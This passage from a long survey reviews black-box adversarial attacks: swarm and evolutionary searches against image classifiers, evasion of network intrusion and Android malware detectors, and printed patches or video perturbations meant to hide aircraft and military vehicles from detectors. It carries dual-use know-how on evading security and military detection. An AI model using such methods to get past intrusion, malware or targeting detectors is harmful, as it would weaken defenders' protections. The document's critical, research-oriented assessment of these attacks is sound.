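Forcing a particular wrong label, known as a targeted attack, was harder. AdversarialPSO succeeded in about 72 per cent of such attempts on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, compared with at least 96 per cent for ZOO. Another 2019 paper, *Attacking Black-Box Image Classifiers with Particle Swarm Optimization*, reports that its variant succeeded in up to 96.0 per cent of targeted attacks, with fewer queries and less feedback from the model. The paper lists affiliations with the Beijing Institute of Technology and Aerospace Times Feihong Technology, a Chinese aerospace company. The company's involvement is a sign of industry interest, but not evidence of military use.

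### How large a swarm?

More particles find an adversarial input more often, but each one costs a query per round. Mosli and colleagues measured the trade-off on 100 CIFAR-10 images, this time with a fixed limit and without the reduction stage:

| Particles | Largest change to a pixel | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 63% | 215 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 90% | 912 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 96% | 1,618 |
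| 100 | 0.075 | 83% | 2,764 |

A swarm with ten times as many particles needed only about 7.5 times as many queries, because larger swarms finish in fewer rounds. An attacker could also rerun the small swarm. If its failures were due only to chance, three attempts would succeed on 95 per cent of images, using about 650 queries. The real success rate is probably lower, because some images are harder than others. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) compared 59 black-box attacks in *BlackboxBench* and found that images far from the decision boundary needed more queries whichever attack they used.

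With 10 particles, the attack's success rate fell from 63 per cent when the program started by changing a tenth of the pixel values to 43 per cent when it started by changing them all.

### Breeding images and changing single pixels

PSO particles survive from round to round and remember where they have been. A genetic algorithm replaces most of its population each time. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, start with random perturbations of one image and score each by

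$$\text{Fitness}(x) = \log f(x)_t - \log \sum_{j \neq t} f(x)_j$$

where $f(x)_t$ is the model's confidence in the target label $t$. With a confidence of 0.2 the fitness is about −1.4, and above 0.5 it is positive, so the attack has certainly succeeded. The best image goes into the next generation unchanged. The program fills the other places with children of two parents, and fitter images are more likely to become parents. A child takes each pixel from one parent or the other, after which the program adds noise to a few pixels and clips the result to the permitted limit.

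Mosli and colleagues ran GenAttack, which uses a genetic algorithm, with its recommended settings on the same datasets. On CIFAR-10 the two attacks used similar numbers of queries, 1,360 for GenAttack and 1,224 for AdversarialPSO. On ImageNet GenAttack used 8,590 queries and succeeded on 75 per cent of images, while AdversarialPSO used 2,833 and succeeded on 82 per cent. But the researchers stopped GenAttack after 5,000 generations, and its creators recommend up to 100,000. GenAttack's creators report complete success with an average of 11,081 queries, so AdversarialPSO's advantage is speed, and a patient attacker might prefer GenAttack.

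Differential evolution makes new candidates from the differences between old ones. It is best known from Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, who allowed themselves to change one pixel, by any amount. Each candidate is just five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. The program keeps 400 candidates and makes a child for each from three others chosen at random:

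$$x_{\text{child}} = x_{r1} + 0.5\,(x_{r2} - x_{r3})$$

If the red values of the three are 200, 120 and 60, the child gets 200 + 0.5 × (120 − 60) = 230. (The paper prints a plus sign inside the brackets, which would give 290, above the maximum of 255.) A child replaces its parent only if it scores better. The search runs for up to 100 rounds, or about 40,000 queries.

The headline success rate of 68 per cent comes from a version of CIFAR-10 whose makers had already rotated, blurred and otherwise degraded the images. On the original version, the rate was between 23 and 35 per cent, depending on the network. On ImageNet, it was 16 per cent against an old classifier called AlexNet. Roith and colleagues reran the ImageNet test and got 15 per cent for AlexNet but only 7 per cent for a newer model, InceptionV3. The result is more interesting as evidence about decision boundaries than as a threat.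 To use the attack, an enemy would have to alter the digital feed between the camera and the model, because nobody can paint a real vehicle so that exactly one chosen pixel changes in the image from an approaching drone.

### Newer attacks need fewer queries

None of the more recent comparisons here runs PSO under the same conditions as its rivals, but indirect evidence suggests that it now compares poorly. Square Attack, published in 2020, keeps a single candidate. It adds a coloured square at a random place, queries the model, and keeps the square if the score improves. According to figures that Roith and colleagues collected, it failed on 0.3 per cent of images and averaged 197 queries against InceptionV3, the ImageNet model that Mosli and colleagues had also attacked with AdversarialPSO. AdversarialPSO used 14 times as many queries and failed on 18 per cent of images, even though it could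 loosen its own limit and Square Attack could not.

The closest modern relative of PSO is consensus-based optimisation, which Roith and colleagues tested. Its particles have no memory of their own best positions. They all drift towards one weighted average,

$$c = \frac{\sum_n x_n\, e^{-\alpha f(x_n)}}{\sum_n e^{-\alpha f(x_n)}}$$

where $f$ is a loss, so lower is better. With $\alpha$ at 10, a particle with a loss of 0.2 counts about 20 times as much as one with a loss of 0.5. With a very large $\alpha$ the average becomes the position of the best particle, much as in PSO. Random noise, stronger for particles far from the average, keeps the search going. This method averaged 417 queries on InceptionV3 and 140 on an older network, VGG-16, where half the successful attacks needed no more than 10. When Roith and colleagues demanded a particular wrong label on InceptionV3, the average rose to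 14,478, and a method that estimates gradients from random samples did better.

The same experiments suggest that the kind of change a swarm tries matters more than how the swarm moves. When each particle encoded the positions and sizes of 50 squares, the attack failed on 21 per cent of images. When the program instead added random squares directly to the particles' images, as Square Attack does, the failure rate fell to 1.2 per cent. Image classifiers of this type are sensitive to square patches, so a search designed to exploit that sensitivity has less to discover.

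Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, compared a genetic algorithm, four versions of differential evolution and two other population searches. They cite PSO but did not run it. Each search had 500 candidates and up to 500 rounds. The permitted change to each pixel had far more influence than the choice of algorithm:

| Largest change to a pixel | Best success rate, CIFAR-10 | Best success rate, ImageNet |
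|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 100% |

Carlini and Wagner, who had the gradient, needed changes of only about 0.004 on ImageNet. Ready-made evolutionary searches, which work without the gradient, evidently need much larger perturbations. Evolution also contributed little to some of the successes in the table. When Zarzecki and Arabas removed the penalty for large perturbations, practically every success came in the first round, before the search had improved anything. At a limit of 0.2, a fifth of the full brightness range, 500 samples of random noise were enough to change the label of more than half the CIFAR-10 images. With a mild penalty, however, the genetic algorithm raised its success rate at that limit from 57 to 97 per cent.

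Zarzecki and Arabas argue that a population is useful because the problem has many separate local optima. When they ran a simple local search repeatedly on the same image, it ended at different perturbations. But an attacker needs only one perturbation that works, which may be why Square Attack does so well with a single candidate.

The strongest attacks that Zheng and colleagues tested combine queries with a surrogate model. The attacker uses the surrogate to find promising directions and the target's outputs to correct them. An attacker who has a reasonable surrogate therefore wastes effort by starting a swarm from random noise. But PSO is simple to program, runs on an ordinary laptop, and works whatever its numbers represent. They can be the colours of a patch, the places where an object gives off heat, or the timing of network packets, so researchers have also used PSO against thermal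 cameras and intrusion detectors.

### Who would answer the queries?

All these figures depend on the target answering every query promptly and in private. Mosli and colleagues, who had online services in mind, point out that an operator would easily notice hundreds of thousands of queries, and suggest that attackers could spread them over many computers and hide them among decoys. Attackers cannot query a detector on a drone or a closed military network this way. In the field, the closest they can come is to put an object where the enemy's drone will see it and watch what the drone does.

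If an army could arrange 20 such trials a day, the 1,224 queries that AdversarialPSO needed for one small picture would take two months. The drone's owner might have retrained the model by then, and weather, distance and the pilot's choices would have added noise to every result. The solution would also work only on that one picture. A painted pattern has to work from many angles, so each candidate would have to be scored on perhaps 50 views, for a total of about 61,000 queries.

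The search must therefore run on a copy, and what kind of copy decides whether PSO is worth using:

- **A copy with readable parameters.** Here the attacker can compute gradients and has little reason to use a swarm. An exception is a problem without useful gradients, such as choosing among a few paints that happen to be in stock. Shu and colleagues used PSO on a model they could inspect because it let them set unusual goals, such as a chosen number of pixels and a chosen confidence in the wrong label.
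- **A working unit that will not give up its parameters.** This is the most plausible military use. If troops recover a drone's guidance module with encrypted storage, they can still feed it images on a workbench and record its answers. At 30 images a second, 1,224 queries take 41 seconds, and 61,000 take 34 minutes.
- **A surrogate that the attacker trained.** PSO offers little here either, because the gradients are available.

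On the workbench, however, PSO's main advantage, that it needs fewer queries, matters little. Even the 1.28 million queries of the highest ZOO estimate would take only 12 hours there, and ZOO finds smaller perturbations. Saving queries matters when an attacker can send them but has reason to limit them, as with a commercial service that charges or monitors its users. Against a fielded detector, even a thousand queries are too many. A detector's owner can query it freely and so is better placed than an enemy to use such a search, and testers do use them.

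Transfer attacks have improved a good deal since 2019. Mosli and colleagues included one that trained a surrogate with 4,650 queries and succeeded on only 25 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, the best pair of transfer methods averaged a 78.5 per cent success rate across other ImageNet models without any queries, close to what AdversarialPSO had achieved with 2,833 queries. The rate would probably be lower against a military detector trained on other data. An enemy able to run a few real trials would do best to prepare several patterns on surrogates and use the trials to choose among them.

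### When only a label comes back

A fielded system would rarely reveal a confidence score. An observer might see that a drone locked on or flew past, which is at most a label. AdversarialPSO's fitness function fails when only a label is available, because the attacker cannot tell a confidence of 0.99 from one of 0.51 while the label stays the same. The first term of the fitness is then zero for every particle, so only the penalty distinguishes them, and it is smallest for the image with the least change. The swarm therefore moves back towards the original image, away from any solution.

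Attacks that work with labels alone start at the other end. They take an image that the model already gets wrong, however distorted, and bring it closer to the original while the label stays wrong. The three-pixel classifier from earlier, $s = 2x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 - 0.7$, labels the image (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) "vehicle". Turn the first pixel black and the second white, and (0, 1, 0.5) gives "background". Now halve the distance to the original repeatedly:

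| Share of the distortion kept | Image | Label |
|---|---|---|
| All | (0, 1, 0.5) | background |
| 1/2 | (0.3, 0.7, 0.5) | background |
| 1/4 | (0.45, 0.55, 0.5) | background |
| 1/8 | (0.525, 0.475, 0.5) | background |
| 1/16 | (0.563, 0.438, 0.5) | vehicle |

The attacker goes back one row and has an adversarial input after five queries, without seeing a score. Its $L_2$ distance from the original is 0.106, while the shortest possible is about 0.067. Label-only attacks reduce that distance by moving along the boundary in search of a nearer point. AdversarialPSO's reduction stage is a crude version of this search, and in Huawei's code it uses only the label. An attacker who sees only labels could therefore keep that stage and replace the other two.

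In an image with thousands of pixels, the search along the boundary takes many queries. Alzantot and colleagues report that an attack with only partial access to the model's answers took about 72 times as many queries on ImageNet as their own attack, GenAttack. GenAttack averaged 11,081 queries, which puts the other attack at roughly 800,000 for one image. Later label-only attacks need fewer queries, and the best one in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues is again guided by a surrogate. Making 800,000 queries would take about seven and a half hours on a captured module answering 30 times a second, but more than a century at 20 field trials a day.

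## Do evolutionary attacks get past network intrusion detection?

In laboratory tests, evolutionary searches have gotten most malicious records past some intrusion detectors. But in the West Point study by Alhajjar and colleagues, particle swarm optimization did no better on average than random changes. Detectors trained on cleaner data have since resisted other searches well.

Detectors of this kind classify each connection from a row of numbers, such as its duration, the bytes sent and the average packet size, and rarely use the contents of its packets. Software computes this row, the *feature vector*, from the connection's packets, and the classifier receives nothing else. In most experiments, including the one at West Point, the attacker edits the feature vector directly, but a real intruder can only change the packets from which it is computed.

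### Which numbers can an intruder change?

Traffic features can't be changed as freely as pixels, which can each take any brightness independently and still form an image. Alhajjar and colleagues kept the protocol fixed, for example, because turning a TCP connection into a UDP one would break it. In the older of their two datasets, they let the number of bytes sent rise, since a sender can always add empty packets, but not fall, since that might remove part of the attack. Some features can only be 0 or 1, and some pairs must sum to one, such as the shares of connections that go to the same service and to different services. If the same-service share rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the other must fall from 0.10 to 0.05.

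These rules left 29 of about 120 features changeable in one dataset and 23 of 196 in the other. The searches varied only those features and put the fixed ones back before scoring each candidate. Within the rules, Alhajjar and colleagues set no limit on the size of a change, because nobody inspects traffic records by eye as they would a photograph.

Researchers disagree about what an intruder controls. *A Defensive Framework Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) lets its genetic algorithm change the bytes that the victim's machine sends back. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, rules this out because attackers control what their own computer sends and when, but not how the victim answers. Zaro's rule seems safer for testing, although an intruder can sometimes get a longer reply by requesting more data.

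Features also depend on each other arithmetically. Suppose a connection has 10 packets carrying 5,000 bytes, an average of 500, and a search finds that an average of 400 would pass as benign. Changing only the average would describe traffic that cannot exist, because 10 packets averaging 400 bytes carry only 4,000. The intruder could lower the average by adding empty packets, but not to exactly 400, since two would bring it to 417 and three to 385. Each added packet also raises the packet count and may change the duration, both of which are inputs to the classifier.

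Traffic that could exist on a real network may still be useless to the intruder. *PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a server with traffic. If the intruder lowers the rate until it looks normal, the attack no longer does harm.

### PSO against random changes

Alhajjar and colleagues used two public datasets. NSL-KDD is a revision of a 1999 collection, and UNSW-NB15 is newer and was recorded on an Australian test network. They took the malicious records from the test data (12,828 in NSL-KDD and 45,328 in UNSW-NB15) and altered each one so that a detector would label it normal. The *evasion rate* is the share of malicious records that a detector labels normal.

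They compared four ways of altering the records:

- **PSO** used 200 particles for up to 100 rounds, with the same three weights as the two-pixel example in the previous section.
- **The genetic algorithm** kept 100 candidates for up to 1,000 generations.
- **A generative adversarial network (GAN)** trained two neural networks against each other. One produced altered records and the other tried to tell them from genuine benign traffic.
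- **The random baseline** raised up to 15 features by random amounts, did so 250 times for each record, and kept the version with the best score.

The score was the probability of "benign" from an ensemble that combined the outputs of four classifiers. Alhajjar and colleagues then ran the finished records through those four classifiers, which the searches had attacked directly, and seven others, which the records could fool only by transfer. The study reports the averages for all eleven, and the averages for the two groups were calculated from its figures for each classifier.

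| Average evasion rate (%) | Unmodified | PSO | Genetic | GAN | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NSL-KDD, all eleven** | 36.8 | 57.1 | 65.9 | 66.4 | 58.3 |
| Four in the ensemble | 39.5 | 80.9 | 87.2 | 68.7 | 71.8 |
| Seven others | 35.3 | 43.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 50.6 |
| **UNSW-NB15, all eleven** | 5.0 | 63.2 | 73.7 | 49.9 | 63.2 |
| Four in the ensemble | 9.3 | 75.2 | 84.9 | 38.7 | 55.2 |
| Seven others | 2.5 | 56.4 | 67.3 | 56.2 | 67.7 |

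PSO could score up to 20,000 candidates for each record, compared with 250 for the random baseline, but it did no better on average. It beat random changes on the four classifiers in the ensemble, by 9 percentage points on NSL-KDD and 20 on UNSW-NB15. It did worse than random changes on the seven classifiers outside the ensemble, by 7 points on NSL-KDD and 11 on UNSW-NB15. PSO probably fitted its changes too closely to the four classifiers it could consult, though the cause is uncertain because the methods also made different kinds of change. The genetic algorithm did better than PSO, but on the seven classifiers outside the ensemble it was only 3 points ahead of random changes on NSL-KDD and level with them on UNSW-NB15.

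More than a third of the NSL-KDD attacks evaded the classifiers unmodified, so PSO added about 20 percentage points there, compared with 58 on UNSW-NB15.

The averages also hide an enormous spread. These are the evasion rates for each classifier, with the four members of the ensemble at the top:

| Classifier | NSL-KDD: unmodified | PSO | Random | UNSW-NB15: unmodified | PSO | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
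| Support vector machine | 35.8 | 94.4 | 46.4 | 0.4 | 96.9 | 77.7 |
| Decision tree | 46.9 | 91.8 | 91.1 | 0.1 | 96.9 | 99.5 |
| Naive Bayes | 40.9 | 83.0 | 80.4 | 33.1 | 83.7 | 32.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 34.5 | 54.6 | 69.3 | 3.8 | 23.6 | 10.6 |
| Random forest | 37.8 | 34.0 | 45.5 | 0.6 | 9.6 | 46.0 |
| Neural network | 27.0 | 44.4 | 38.9 | 0.6 | 11.7 | 55.1 |
| Gradient boosting | 32.0 | 1.0 | 33.5 | 0.6 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
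| Logistic regression | 37.6 | 14.2 | 36.6 | 2.5 | 87.0 | 88.8 |
| Linear discriminant | 39.7 | 99.99 | 96.2 | 0.2 | 85.7 | 55.1 |
| Quadratic discriminant | 44.2 | 56.3 | 61.9 | 10.2 | 4.8 | 30.4 |
| Bagging | 28.8 | 54.8 | 41.6 | 2.9 | 97.8 | 99.3 |

On NSL-KDD, PSO got 99.99 per cent of the altered attack records past the linear discriminant, a simple classifier that draws one straight boundary. But it made attacks much easier to catch with gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Gradient boosting let through 32.0 per cent of the unmodified attacks and only 1.0 per cent of the altered ones. On UNSW-NB15, however, it let through 98.1 per cent of the altered attacks.

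Alhajjar and colleagues recommend against using support vector machines and decision trees in intrusion detection, because more than 90 per cent of the records produced by the PSO and genetic searches evaded them. The figures don't really support singling out these two. Both belonged to the ensemble that the searches attacked directly, and on UNSW-NB15 gradient boosting and bagging did just as badly even though the searches never queried them.

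### How far the result reaches

Alhajjar and colleagues did not tune their eleven classifiers, the best of which reached only 83 per cent accuracy on NSL-KDD. They also acknowledge that the benign traffic in that dataset does not represent modern networks. The most serious limit is that the experiment produced only rows of feature values. Experts had judged which features could change without breaking the connection, but nobody built and sent the corresponding packets. In their own tests, Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, treat such results as evidence of a weakness in the model, not as proof that the traffic could exist.

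Benchmark records can also make a detector look better than it is. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a model that scored an F1 of 0.9992 out of 1 on a standard benchmark (F1 combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct). The model takes 78 features as input. A real alert about someone guessing passwords contained only 4 of them, so the software set the rest to zero, and the model labeled the attack normal even though nobody had tried to fool it.

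Zaro's study is a good test of whether weak detectors explain the West Point results. Zaro used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a benchmark with well-known labelling errors, and also removed duplicates. Each of the four detectors had to keep false alarms to about 1 per cent. The attacks could change 42 of 82 features, and the main limit on the size of those changes let them roughly double a typical feature's value. Even under the strongest attack, the detectors caught between 90.9 and 99.7 per cent of the malicious records, so at most about 9 per cent evaded detection.

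Zaro did not run a swarm or a genetic algorithm. This hardly matters for the two detectors built from decision trees, because an exact search for the best change within the limits confirmed their scores. They also caught more than 99 per cent when a typical feature could change fivefold, so the unlimited changes at West Point may not fully explain the difference. Dividing the data randomly did inflate the detectors' scores, since parts of one attack could appear in both training and testing. When Zaro trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, the tree-based detectors still caught 98 per cent of the altered records, but a neural network's detection rate fell from 91 to 80 per cent.

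The same detectors did much worse against kinds of attack they had not been trained on. The random forest caught 76 per cent of these on average, and the two neural networks caught about a quarter. On this evidence, an intruder would be more likely to escape detection by trying a new kind of attack than by disguising an old one.

### When the packets have to work

*Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applied particle swarm optimization to the traffic itself. Its main target was Kitsune, a research system that uses neural networks to detect abnormal traffic. The attack changed the timing of packets and added extra ones, within set limits. A GAN prepared feature vectors near the boundary of a surrogate model, and the swarm searched for real traffic whose features came close to them, without querying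 Kitsune. The swarm used only 10 particles and 5 rounds.

| Malicious traffic | Evasion rate, attacker knows the detector's features (%) | Attacker knows none of them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 99.4 | 83.5 |
| Fuzzing (random requests) | 98.7 | 82.7 |
| Port scan | 97.7 | 35.6 |
| Denial of service | 78.5 | 53.2 |
| Password guessing | 71.8 | 49.5 |
| Distributed denial of service | 55.9 | 33.1 |

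Han and colleagues replayed the altered traffic on a test network to check that it still worked. The botnet found the same eight vulnerable devices as before. Floods of traffic were somewhat weaker because the packets were further apart. Replaying the traffic gives much better evidence of a practical threat than only editing feature vectors.

It is weaker evidence for PSO in particular. When PSO targeted ordinary benign traffic instead of the vectors from the GAN, evasion usually fell by 10 to 20 percentage points, and for fuzzing traffic it fell by more than 90, so success evidently depended heavily on the choice of target. PSO clearly beat random changes here: spreading packets out at random evaded Kitsune with 63 per cent of the botnet traffic and 14 per cent of the distributed flood. But these random changes were not guided by a score, while the West Point baseline kept the best of 250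 tries.

Han and colleagues' high evasion rates are hard to reconcile with Zaro's low ones. Han and colleagues also attacked six classifiers that used flow statistics of the kind Zaro used, with evasion rates of 26 to 85 per cent. But most of those classifiers were mediocre even before the attack, with F1 scores as low as 0.70, whereas Zaro's scored about 0.99, though on different test data. Running the packet attack against detectors trained as carefully as Zaro's would show how much of the gap comes from the detectors.

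Newer attacks on traffic have mostly moved away from swarm methods. A method by You and colleagues builds malicious traffic one packet at a time using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn a reward. A packet sequence always has consistent statistics, and part of the reward depends on the attack still working. They report an average evasion rate of 92.8 per cent on three benchmark datasets.

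Their attack needs feedback from the detector, which an intruder may not get. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that the detector is among the best-protected parts of a network, and someone who can reach it has already defeated the defence. They found that few papers assumed a realistic attacker. An intruder could still learn something by seeing which connections the defenders block, but *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) warns that frequent probing can easily set off alarms.

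*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) describes an attack that avoids the need for feedback from the detector by changing only the timing of the attacker's own packets. On two industrial datasets, this reduced detection of connections with many packets but left detection of other categories almost unchanged. An attack that queried the detector succeeded more often.

### Malware that has to keep running

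Malware detectors face the same problem with files instead of packets. Evolutionary search seems well suited to evading them because it can generate variants from a list of permitted edits. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes such searches as particularly useful when changes must preserve a function, and mentions one that generates malware variants designed to keep working.

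The variants may not keep working. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier attacks on Android malware detectors by running the altered apps on a phone and comparing their behaviour with that of the originals. Many earlier researchers had checked little more than whether an app could be installed. In one set of 50 published adversarial apps, only 8 still worked. The original code of another attack produced 4 apps in 100 attempts against one detector, and none of the 4 ran properly. After Scano and colleagues repaired that code, 32 of 50 apps passed.

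Failures on this scale can make a reported success rate nearly meaningless. If 90 per cent of altered apps evade a detector but only 16 per cent still work, at most 16 per cent do both. But working attacks are possible. In Scano and colleagues' own attack, 46 of 50 apps passed the test when the attacker knew the model. A black-box version of the attack uses a genetic algorithm. Their altered apps also received roughly half as many detections from commercial scanners.

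*Phantomware* (2026) argues formally that no method can guarantee a working, undetected variant for every detector, since a detector might recognise every variant that still functions. This is true but proves little about real products, because a detector that flagged every file would satisfy the argument despite being useless.

Random choice is a strong competitor here too. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on seven types of Android detector that returned only a label, with at most 20 queries for each piece of malware. The method, which also uses reinforcement learning, got 78.8 per cent of the samples past the detectors. Adding harmless code at random achieved 59.4 per cent, within the 56.6 to 65.2 per cent range of three older attacks. These rates assume that the altered apps work. McFadden and colleagues ran the search on the known effects of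 each piece of added code, and argue that the malware behaves as before because its original code stays in place. But Scano and colleagues found that transplanting code in this way often breaks the app.

Hardening can help a great deal, at least for a while. Han and colleagues got the best protection for Kitsune by removing the features that their attack exploited most. McFadden and colleagues instead used adversarial training, which adds successful attacks to the training data. With full access to the hardened detectors, their own attack succeeded 9.9 per cent of the time and an older attack 16.3 per cent. The training also lowered the average F1 score on ordinary apps from 80.4 to 74.8 (out of 100) in the first month of testing.

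In another test, detectors were hardened against only half of the code additions available to the attacker. When the attacker used only that half, 8.7 per cent of attempts succeeded. When the attacker could also use the other half, 91.3 per cent succeeded.

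## Can a printed patch or a paint scheme hide a vehicle from AI?

In digital tests, a patch a tenth as wide as an aircraft has made a detector miss many aircraft it would otherwise find. Patterns on real vehicles have worked less well and less predictably. Nobody has published battlefield measurements, although Russian trucks have carried bold stripes since May 2026, apparently to confuse Ukrainian drones.

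### Patches on aircraft

Nets are an awkward way to hide large objects, and an aircraft under a net may still have a recognisable outline. In *Adversarial patch camouflage against aerial detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) tested whether a patch could hide an aircraft from a detector while covering far less of it than a net does. Most of the group worked at the Dutch research organisation TNO, and some at the Dutch Ministry of Defence. They used satellite and aerial images of aircraft, about 2,200 to optimise the patches and 850 to test them, and attacked YOLOv2 by lowering its objectness scores, as Thys and colleagues had done. An aircraft can point in any direction in an overhead image, so the program rotated each patch through random angles, and the finished patterns were mostly circular.

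The researchers scored the detector against its own results on the unaltered images, so its average precision on those images is 100 per cent by definition. They also tried patches of random coloured noise to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the aircraft.

| Patch | Width, as a share of the aircraft's bounding box | Average precision with noise (%) | Average precision with optimised pattern (%) |
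|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 20% | 52.6 | 5.6 |
| Small, on the aircraft | 10% | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| Two smaller ones, on the aircraft | 7.5% each | 95.4 | 48.9 |
| Small, in muted colours | 10% | 94.3 | 77.4 |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 20% | 99.0 | 83.3 |

On an aircraft 40 metres long and 40 metres wide, the small patch would be 4 metres square, or 1 per cent of the bounding box. A patch of noise that size had little effect, so nearly all of the small patch's effect came from its pattern. The large patch had a larger effect, but about half of it came from covering the aircraft. When the detector's threshold was high enough for four in five detections to be correct, the large patch hid every aircraft.

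Two smaller patches would fit an uneven surface more easily, but they did worse than a single patch of about the same total area. Muted colours, which would make a patch harder for people to spot, removed most of its effect, as did laying the patch on the ground beside the aircraft. The pattern also has to be optimised for the size at which it will be used. Shrinking the large pattern to the small size reduced average precision only to 70.3 per cent, while the pattern optimised at that size reduced it to 37.8 per cent.

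Adhikari and colleagues did not print their patch, but they expected a printed one to have a similar effect because printed patterns had already worked against detectors of people. Later tests on vehicles suggest that this expectation was optimistic.

### Changing the video instead of the vehicle

TNO returned to the subject in 2024 with *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, in which Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf computed a single faint perturbation and laid it over every frame of footage of real military vehicles. Unlike camouflage, this white-box attack doesn't touch the vehicle, but it requires access to the camera or its video feed. They suggest that an insider, a maintenance visit or a compromised software update could provide the access, but consider success unlikely against a well-protected military system.

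The footage came from a public collection and showed nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and a pickup truck. Each drove in a circle 100 metres across, so the camera filmed it from every side. The collection covers distances from 1,000 to 5,000 metres, and the study used footage up to 4,500 metres. The researchers attacked a YOLOv3 detector that they had trained on the same collection. They limited the change to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, which they judged hard for an untrained person to notice.

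To test the effect of distance, the researchers optimised the perturbation only on infrared footage from 1,500 metres and applied it to the rest of the footage. Mean average precision (average precision averaged over the vehicle types, on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.55 to 0.07. Random noise of the same strength lowered it by less than 1 per cent. The reduction was smallest at 2,500 metres, at 78 per cent. It was complete at 4,500 metres, but the detector had scored only 0.10 there without the perturbation. The median reduction across distances is more than 95 per cent in the paper's abstract but 90 per cent in its detailed results.

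To test **vehicle type**, they optimised on the BMP-2 and a civilian SUV and applied the result to the other seven vehicles:

| Footage | Mean average precision, unaltered | With the perturbation | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible light, day | 0.70 | 0.19 | 75% |
| Infrared, day | 0.62 | 0.02 | 97% |
| Infrared, night | 0.63 | 0.08 | 87% |

In visible light, the reduction varied a good deal between vehicles. The detector's score fell from 0.93 to 0.20 for the T-72, but only from 0.92 to 0.41 for the BTR-70, a wheeled troop carrier.

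There is less evidence on orientation and position. The averages include many views because the vehicles turned and moved through the frame, but the study does not report results for each view. An attack that failed only on vehicles seen head-on could still produce these figures.

The perturbation did not carry over well to other cameras. One made for visible light lowered the infrared scores by 7 per cent by day and 2 per cent at night. Each kind of footage had its own detector, so the failure could come from the different images, the different detector or both. Van Lier and colleagues point out that a detector that suddenly stops finding anything, even ordinary cars, could make its operator suspicious.

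### Printed patches seen from above

Woo and Lee's study deals with something an army could actually put on a vehicle. The roof patch described earlier was a sheet of coated paper measuring 119 by 84 centimetres. They also designed strips, 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, to lie on the ground around the car. In the digital tests the detector's average precision on cars without patches was 56 per cent, and Woo and Lee included random patterns for comparison:

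| Placement | Average precision with a random pattern (%) | Average precision with the optimised pattern (%) | Average fall in objectness with the optimised pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 20.0 | 6.0 | 73 |
| On the ground, three sides | 27.3 | 7.5 | 86 |
| On the ground, two sides | 39.7 | 10.9 | 67 |

A random pattern on the roof cut average precision from 56 to 20 per cent, and optimising the pattern cut it by another 14 points. More than two thirds of the total drop required no knowledge of the detector. The result differs from that for the small patch on aircraft, probably because the roof patch covers much more of the vehicle.

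In the printed trials, cameras filmed three cars from about 40 metres above a side street and from a drone 60 metres above a car park. Each score is the average objectness with the patch divided by the average without it, so a lower score is better for the attacker. On the street, the roof patch scored between 0.20 and 0.34, and the ground strips scored 0.43 and 0.75. In the car park, the roof patch scored 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75. The paper's abstract quotes only the street results for the roof patch, which makes the patch look more dependable than it was. The caption of the physical results cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so these measurements may be older than the study that reports them.

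Suppose a detector normally gives a car an objectness of 0.9 and reports anything above 0.4. A ratio of 0.25 would lower the score to about 0.23, and the detector would miss the car. A ratio of 0.75 would lower it only to about 0.68, so the detector would still find the car. Woo and Lee do not report how often the detector missed the cars in the printed trials. They also do not report how a printed random pattern would have done, which would be the more useful result to have, given the digital results.

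The ground strips did best on screen but worse than the roof patch outdoors. According to Woo and Lee, this is because the strips depend on their exact position around the car, so small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disrupt them, while a roof patch moves with the vehicle. The strips are also useless once the car drives away.

### A car wrapped from end to end

Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, covered the whole body of a Peugeot 307 in printed matte film. They photographed it outdoors, facing each of the four compass directions, from two distances on the ground and from a roof about two storeys up. Together with photographs taken before the wrapping, this made 394 images. They ran six detectors that other people had trained on everyday photographs:

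| Detector | Plain car missed (%) | Wrapped car missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 3.9 | 17.0 |
| YOLOv8 | 4.7 | 10.5 |
| YOLO11 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| RT-DETR | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.6 | 10.4 |
| SSD | 14.1 | 12.7 |

Even YOLOv5 found the wrapped car in 83 per cent of the images, and two detectors found it more often than the plain car. A week passed between the two sets of photographs, and the test included no car wrapped in an ordinary pattern. Differences of two or three percentage points could easily come from the weather or the camera's position.

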